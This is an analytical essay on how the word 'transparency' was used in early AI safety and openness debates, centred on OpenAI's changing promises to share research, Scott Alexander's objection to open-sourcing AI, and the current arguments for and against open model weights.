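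Others would object that transparency takes away a developer's competitive advantage. Hibbard replied only that the stakes for humanity outweigh this loss, but people who favour secrecy appeal to the same stakes, since they fear what a careless rival would do with the lead. He also had to justify too much at once, because he asked developers to disclose both what their AI is for and how it works. A company loses little by stating its AI's purpose but may lose a lot by publishing how it works. Bostrom judged openness about goals separately from openness about code, so he could favour one without defending the other.

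In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), Hibbard finally listed what he wanted developers to publish: source code, design documents, training procedures, and the goals and instructions that owners and operators give their systems. He wanted countries to cut off any AI that talks to the public online and doesn't meet this standard. He rejected confidential auditors because he thought companies would capture them. The list removes most of the ambiguity from "transparency", but it omits the trained weights, so the public would know how a company made its model and what the company told it to do without being able to examine what the model had learned.

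### Keeping the senses apart

Four years before the petition, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) discussed all three kinds of transparency without running them together. It probably helped that the paper applied the word "transparent" only to governments.

Goertzel and Pitt preferred open development, but called this an intuition and said that nobody could weigh the considerations rigorously. They distrusted elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, and pointed out that a secret group can lose control of its work through defection or force. They also argued that outside theorists can find flaws in a design only if they can see it. The risk they saw in openness was that terrorists might take the code and build something terrible. They noted that terrorist groups already make little use of the dangerous knowledge in textbooks and on the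 Internet, apparently because few of their members can turn it into working technology, but they could not estimate how far this would continue to protect people.

Goertzel and Pitt discussed legibility of design separately in their paper. They recommended writing a few stable top-level goals into an AI and having it derive the rest, but warned that it might still act against the goals its designers had written down. They discussed inspection when they imagined a community of AIs that keep one another in line. This would be easier if the AIs could read each other's minds, which favours systems that store knowledge explicitly, such as Cyc, a project that represents knowledge as logical statements. Most researchers, they added, doubted such a system could ever reach general intelligence. They never suggested that publishing the code would let humans see as much as the other AIs could.

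Bostrom and Krakovna also kept the senses apart, distinguishing kinds of openness by what a project reveals. Muehlhauser used "transparency" for both clear designs and inspectable systems, but he named a research programme for each, so he combined the two meanings deliberately.

### Did people talk past each other?

The broadest claim of confusion came after this period and from outside this group. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) called the term "overburdened" in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* and said that people often talk past each other as a result. In their account, policymakers make vague demands and engineers build things that may not meet them. Their co-author Zachary Lipton had separated transparency from after-the-fact explanation in 2016.

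As evidence, they survey the literature and set out seven definitions, each from a different perspective. For a scientist trying to reproduce a result, transparency means disclosing whatever is needed to repeat it, and for a fairness researcher it means disclosing how a system represents and treats different groups. They also cite Europe's data protection law, which has left lawyers and engineers unsure what its phrase "meaningful information" requires.

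This shows that the word has many meanings and that a law can be vague. Mei and colleagues don't give a case in which two parties meant different things and failed to notice, and they don't estimate how often that happens. The lawyers arguing about "meaningful information" know that they disagree. The survey suggests that people also seem to talk past each other because they want different things. Companies that deploy AI want people to use it, owners of data want to protect trade secrets, and users want to know whether to trust the system. Mei and colleagues accept that no single measure can satisfy everyone, and a better definition wouldn't change that.

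None of the seven definitions concerns rival developers racing to build general AI, or a machine with a hidden goal. The survey mostly covers consumer services and ordinary machine learning, so it supports the suspicion about early safety writing only by analogy.

Later work confirms that "transparency" has many meanings. *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (2023) reports that people sometimes use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably with "transparency", and that "transparency" can also mean a social ideal of openness. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a reading of the EU's AI Act, treats transparency as an umbrella term, and *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) reviews tensions between the ways different disciplines conceive of it. The most telling example is one of the definitions that *Comprehensive Analysis of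 Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) collects from ten publications. It defines transparency as clear communication about how a system makes decisions, "facilitated by the availability of training datasets". This assumes that people who have the data will understand the decisions, which would need to be shown.

Two studies from 2026 asked people directly, where the studies above looked at what people write. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a project at Geneva University Hospitals in which 13 of 29 respondents had never come across AI transparency, but 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important, so at least nine people endorsed an idea that was new to them. The paper sorts 275 of the respondents' statements into 74 categories. When participants ranked features, 84% called it essential to be able to ask for a human to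 review an automated decision, compared with 68% for an explanation of the factors behind it. A right to human review is valuable, but it doesn't make the system more visible. We can't conclude much about AI safety from one small hospital study, but it does show how readily people approve of the word before they have agreed on what it covers.

Smith and colleagues give the best evidence against Mei's diagnosis. The 250 users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers in their survey agreed closely about what they wanted, which would be surprising if people misunderstood one another as badly as Mei and colleagues feared. The evidence is limited because respondents chose from a fixed list, and two people can both pick "accuracy" while imagining quite different ways of getting it. But builders and policymakers, the two groups that Mei and colleagues thought were failing to understand each other, were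 about equally content with current practice, and 49% of policymakers said that it reflected their needs very well. Users were dissatisfied, which Smith and colleagues attribute to builders' greater influence over which features exist.

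## Did the mixed usage change what people worked on or published?

The several meanings of "transparency" could have led people to worse choices about research and publication in three ways, and each would have left different evidence.

People might have assumed that publishing code gave a laboratory the safety benefits of understanding its model. Evidence of this would be a developer or funder who treated releasing code as a substitute for interpretability research. Alternatively, researchers who wanted legible designs and researchers who wanted to inspect trained networks might have thought they agreed because both groups asked for transparency, and so never argued about which kind of work deserved funding. Or a developer that announced what its systems could do might have seemed open about its precautions, when outsiders had learned only how far its work had progressed.

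OpenAI is the best place to look. It put "open" in its name, and its legal fight with Musk led to the release of emails in which its founders discussed what the word meant.

### What OpenAI promised to share

In its launch announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The announcement didn't mention transparency or suggest that publishing would help anyone understand what a trained model does. OpenAI said it believed AI should be an extension of individual human wills and as widely distributed as possible.

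Musk and Altman gave their reasons in the interview that *Should AI Be Open?* quotes. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, much as the decent majority of humans contains the bad ones. He said nothing could counteract a single enormously powerful AI if it went wrong or fell into bad hands. Altman also promised that "[a]nything the group develops will be available to everyone," which was much broader than the promise about release in the announcement.

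The founders had privately agreed on something narrower. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a June 2015 message in which Altman proposed an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source and which not. Musk agreed. Three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. In his reply, Musk criticised the corporate structure but not this rule.

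OpenAI's later public statements came closer to the private plan. In March 2016 a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, and Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, drafted an answer that Musk approved. OpenAI also had to describe its mission in its tax filings, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison 2026) compares those descriptions year by year. An undated OpenAI mission page is from when the organisation had 60 full-time staff, and OpenAI's charter is from 2018.

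In 2019 OpenAI had a model, GPT-2, that could write convincing short stories and product reviews. Fearing abuse, it at first withheld three of the four versions, along with the training text and training code, VentureBeat reported. It released the larger versions in stages later that year. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's (2024) reply to Musk's lawsuit.

| Date | Statement or decision | What OpenAI would share | What it would hold back |
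|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Launch announcement | Papers, posts and code; any patents | Not mentioned |
| December 2015 | Altman's interview | Anything it developed | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Answer for *Wired* | Its research, for the time being; the benefits of all its research | Perhaps a dangerous technology, at least at first |
| 2016 | Tax filing | Its plans and capabilities | Not mentioned |
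| Undated | Mission page | Papers, software tools and blog posts | Technologies that raise safety concerns, but nothing for private benefit |
| 2018 | Charter | Most of its research for now; increasingly, work on safety, policy and standards | A growing part of its other research |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | One of the four versions at first | The other three for a time, the training text and the training code |
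| 2024 | Reply to the lawsuit | Wide access to its products, some of it free; some open-source contributions | The science and code behind general AI |

In 2018 OpenAI also deleted the words about sharing its plans and capabilities from its tax filing.

"Open" in OpenAI's name covered two promises, to share research and to share its benefits. A company can share the benefits without sharing the research, for example by offering a free chatbot and explaining nothing about it. The founders knew the difference, but outsiders couldn't tell from the name which promise it stood for. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* takes the name to have meant that the models would be open source. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought people would expect a company with that name to be more transparent than Facebook.

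This ambiguity could have affected people's decisions to join OpenAI, because the founders used openness to recruit. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch text was to attract talent, and OpenAI was offering researchers less than its rivals did. Some may have accepted lower pay because they expected the openness to last, though the emails don't show that anyone did. Any confusion would have been about how long the openness would last, not about whether anyone understood the models.

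### Alexander's objection and the replies

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?*. He imagined people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from Model T Ford parts, but that destroys the hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. They send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

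He applied this to a race between "Dr. Good", who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who doesn't. Dr. Amoral is faster, so Dr. Good can win only with a big head start. If Dr. Good publishes the design before finishing the tests, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on. Bostrom later made a similar argument about a leader who needs six more months.

Alexander thought AI might go from cow-level to far beyond human intelligence within weeks, which he called a hard takeoff. On his rough scale of evolutionary effort, a cow scores 90, a chimpanzee 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and a modern human 100, so most of the differences that matter in practice lie in a tiny range. Builders would then have trouble knowing whether a system that was stable at cow level would stay stable above human level. They would need to do a lot of careful work at cow level, and publication would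 take away the time for it.

He also argued that openness helps least in the situations where people most want it. If AI develops slowly, governments can break up a monopoly, as they had threatened to do to Microsoft. If it develops so fast that a company could defeat an army before anyone noticed, it is probably too fast for anyone to control. He also thought a company taking over the world would be far less bad than extinction. If extinction is a hundred times worse, publishing isn't worth an extra one-percentage-point risk of extinction, even if it is certain to prevent the takeover. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction will reach a different answer.

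Alexander used "open source" in the same sense as Altman and described the founders' aim fairly. But he attacked a policy of releasing everything, which Altman had promised in the interview and the founders had privately ruled out. At the end of his essay, he hoped OpenAI had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had proposed one four weeks earlier. So some of the public dispute was about a policy OpenAI didn't have, because its leaders hadn't clearly stated the limits of their promise.

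On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out, sent Musk the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI wouldn't "magically solve the safety problem". Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised Alexander's scenario and accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term and possibly the medium term. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

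Of the exchanges in the emails, that one comes closest to showing an argument about openness affecting a publication policy. Alexander's essay may have sharpened the policy, but it can't have prompted it, because Altman's proposal about the board came first.

Hibbard, who wanted AI projects to be public so that people could watch their makers, rejected the idea of a hard takeoff. He expected the first human-level AI to need more computing power than most institutions have and to use it fairly efficiently already, which would leave little room for a sudden leap. He also cited mammal brains, whose neurons stay about 2.6 links apart across a ten-thousandfold range of volumes. Larger brains need more connections per neuron to achieve this, so if AI works similarly, adding neurons would take steadily more resources. The comparison with brains is weak because an artificial network need not follow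 the same rule, but his guess about computing power has held up better.

He also disagreed with Altman, though both were prominent supporters of openness. Altman expected many AIs that would keep one another in check, whereas he expected a few large AIs to dominate, because intelligence earns money and money buys more intelligence. He thought people would have to watch these AIs. He didn't share Alexander's trust in government, because he feared that AI's complexity would let companies steer their own regulators.

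Other replies were equally specific, and the people disagreeing about transparency did not need the word explained to them first. Krakovna wrote in August 2016 that people disagreed, within the AI safety community as well as outside it, over the risks of concentrated power and of misuse. A later critique, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, objected that OpenAI had given DeepMind a close competitor and that its published results would help create more.

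### Looking for distorted choices

OpenAI's founders thought openness would make AI safer because no single AI would dominate. Altman had told Musk in June 2015 that this distributed version of the future seemed the safest. They may have been wrong, and Bostrom pointed out that AIs built from shared code might share a flaw. But their argument didn't assume that publishing code would let people understand a model, so it didn't rely on the two meanings of "transparency".

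Clark (2018), testifying for OpenAI to a committee of the US House of Representatives, treated opaque systems as a research problem. He said that AI behaviour that seems alien even to the system's developers might cause accidents or rule out uses that require firm guarantees, and he thought safety research might solve some of these problems. When Brockman and Sutskever spoke at a conference in 2019, VentureBeat likewise listed the transparency of AI and the responsible disclosure of research as separate topics.

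The public was more likely to make the mistake. Lawrence (2015), in *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, complained that people imagine researchers programming an intelligence directly and telling it how to react. Anyone who believes this will expect published code to show how an AI behaves. Lawrence argued that open algorithms were only a first step and that data mattered too. An article from the trade publisher Packt took OpenAI's charter to mean that transparency would be the key to safe AI, because OpenAI had promised to cooperate with other institutions. The article pointed out the tension with OpenAI's statement, also in the charter, that it expected to publish less. There is no sign that the article influenced anyone's research.

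Researchers also argued openly about whether to design clear systems or inspect opaque ones. Muehlhauser had named both programmes. Dewey, at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had compared MIRI's theory with a rival approach, and Soares had replied. Dewey would have had no reason to make the comparison if he had thought that everyone already agreed about transparency.

In OpenAI's case, it is more plausible that people counted openness about capabilities as openness about safety. OpenAI wrote in its 2016 tax filing that it wanted to help the world build safe AI and, in the next sentence, that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities, but it didn't mention sharing safety methods. Readers could easily have thought that sharing capabilities was part of making AI safe. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI separated the two. It expected to publish less in general but to make safety research a larger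 part of what it shared, roughly as Bostrom had recommended.

It is harder to judge how well OpenAI kept to that. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, the company says it wants to share work "that otherwise wouldn't have been published", so some safety research had been staying inside the company. The post mentions ideas that were unfinished and pieces that were too technical for the main blog. Those are ordinary reasons for not publishing, but the post doesn't indicate how much else remained private.

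There seems to be no study of how the wording affected grants, hiring or publication. None of the documents from OpenAI, MIRI or Open Philanthropy records a decision that somebody justified by moving from one sense of "transparency" to another. This is weak evidence that nobody did so, because a funder misled by the word would be unlikely to write that down. The emails also cover only one laboratory, whose founders chose their words with unusual care.

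### Misuse, power, speed and money

The rival explanation is that people mostly understood one another and disagreed about the world. The exchange over Alexander's essay was almost entirely about misuse, concentrated power and the speed of progress. The participants kept returning to nuclear weapons, which raise the issues of misuse and concentrated power. Altman first proposed OpenAI to Musk as a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose results would belong to the world. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reports a dispute among investors over whether anyone would open-source the Manhattan Project.

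The influence of money is harder to assess because OpenAI's finances and publishing policy changed at about the same time. According to the company's 2024 account, it had announced $1 billion in funding but raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. In early 2017 it realised that general AI would need billions of dollars a year for computing, and late that year it decided to create a for-profit company. In 2018 it dropped the promise to share plans and capabilities, and published a charter saying that it expected to publish less. OpenAI gave safety and security as the reasons, though elsewhere in the charter it wrote that it expected to need substantial resources.

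The order of events partly supports OpenAI's account. A year before the company says it understood the costs, Sutskever had already written that it should become less open, so the plan didn't come from a need for money. But he expected this to happen as general AI got closer, and a company with investors has its own reasons to decide that the time has come. OpenAI also wrote its account to defend itself against Musk and chose which emails to quote.

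Events after 2019 weaken the safety explanation. Giansiracusa points out that OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, closed, but Facebook later released an open alternative. After that, keeping GPT-3 closed prevented less misuse, though it still protected OpenAI's product. Willison (2025) quotes Altman as saying that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, and that not everyone there agreed.

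Musk's lawsuit called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024). In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims (Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026)). The court never decided what OpenAI had owed the public under the word "open". Musk said he would appeal (Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Musk's "Yup" is evidence that he accepted less sharing of the science, but not that he accepted what happened later with Microsoft.

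### The case for open models today

The leading laboratories in 2026 are few, rich and mostly closed, so people who defend open models can no longer rely on some of the founders' assumptions. They now begin their case for openness with that change. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that scientists and engineers increasingly need permission from a few people at a small number of companies to work at the frontier (Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*). He thinks that if advanced AI could endanger humanity, more of the best researchers should be studying it. In his view, safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation, and secrecy reduces the number of people who can find them.

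Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of a "digital feudalism" in which users depend on services that they can't meaningfully inspect, adapt or control. With a downloaded model, a hospital can keep patient records on its own machines and continue using the version it has tested, whatever the developer does next.

Openness can also help people understand models, which is the argument most relevant to the suspicion of confusion. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a forum post that starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source, calls it key to progress on interpretability. Someone who says open weights help safety for this reason is making a causal claim, which others can check by counting the interpretability results that depended on open models.

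On misuse, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from Alexander's newer blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the defenders' answer that criminals will get open models anyway, so law-abiding people should have them for protection. It also reports the other side's worries that AI may now be superhuman at hacking and that anyone can use an open model for crime.

Konwinski's comparison with aviation is weakest for dangerous models whose weights people have already copied. Authorities can ground every plane of a faulty type until engineers repair it, but nobody can withdraw copied weights in the same way. The comparison holds better for models that aren't yet dangerous, because researchers can learn something about later models from their flaws.

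Some advocates of openness accept much less than full release. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* ranks openness above nearly everything else but argues that small increases do a lot of good. It compares two documents that describe how a company's models should behave, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and finds that the Model Spec reveals more of the company's intentions and so invites more criticism. Publishing such a document is close to Krakovna's proposal to release the objective without the optimiser, and it gives rivals little help.

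The forum post that praises open source for interpretability also predicts that attack will far outpace defence in the long run. As AI speeds up science, many new weapons of mass destruction may appear. Even if defenders can protect infrastructure, human bodies will remain about as vulnerable as they are now.
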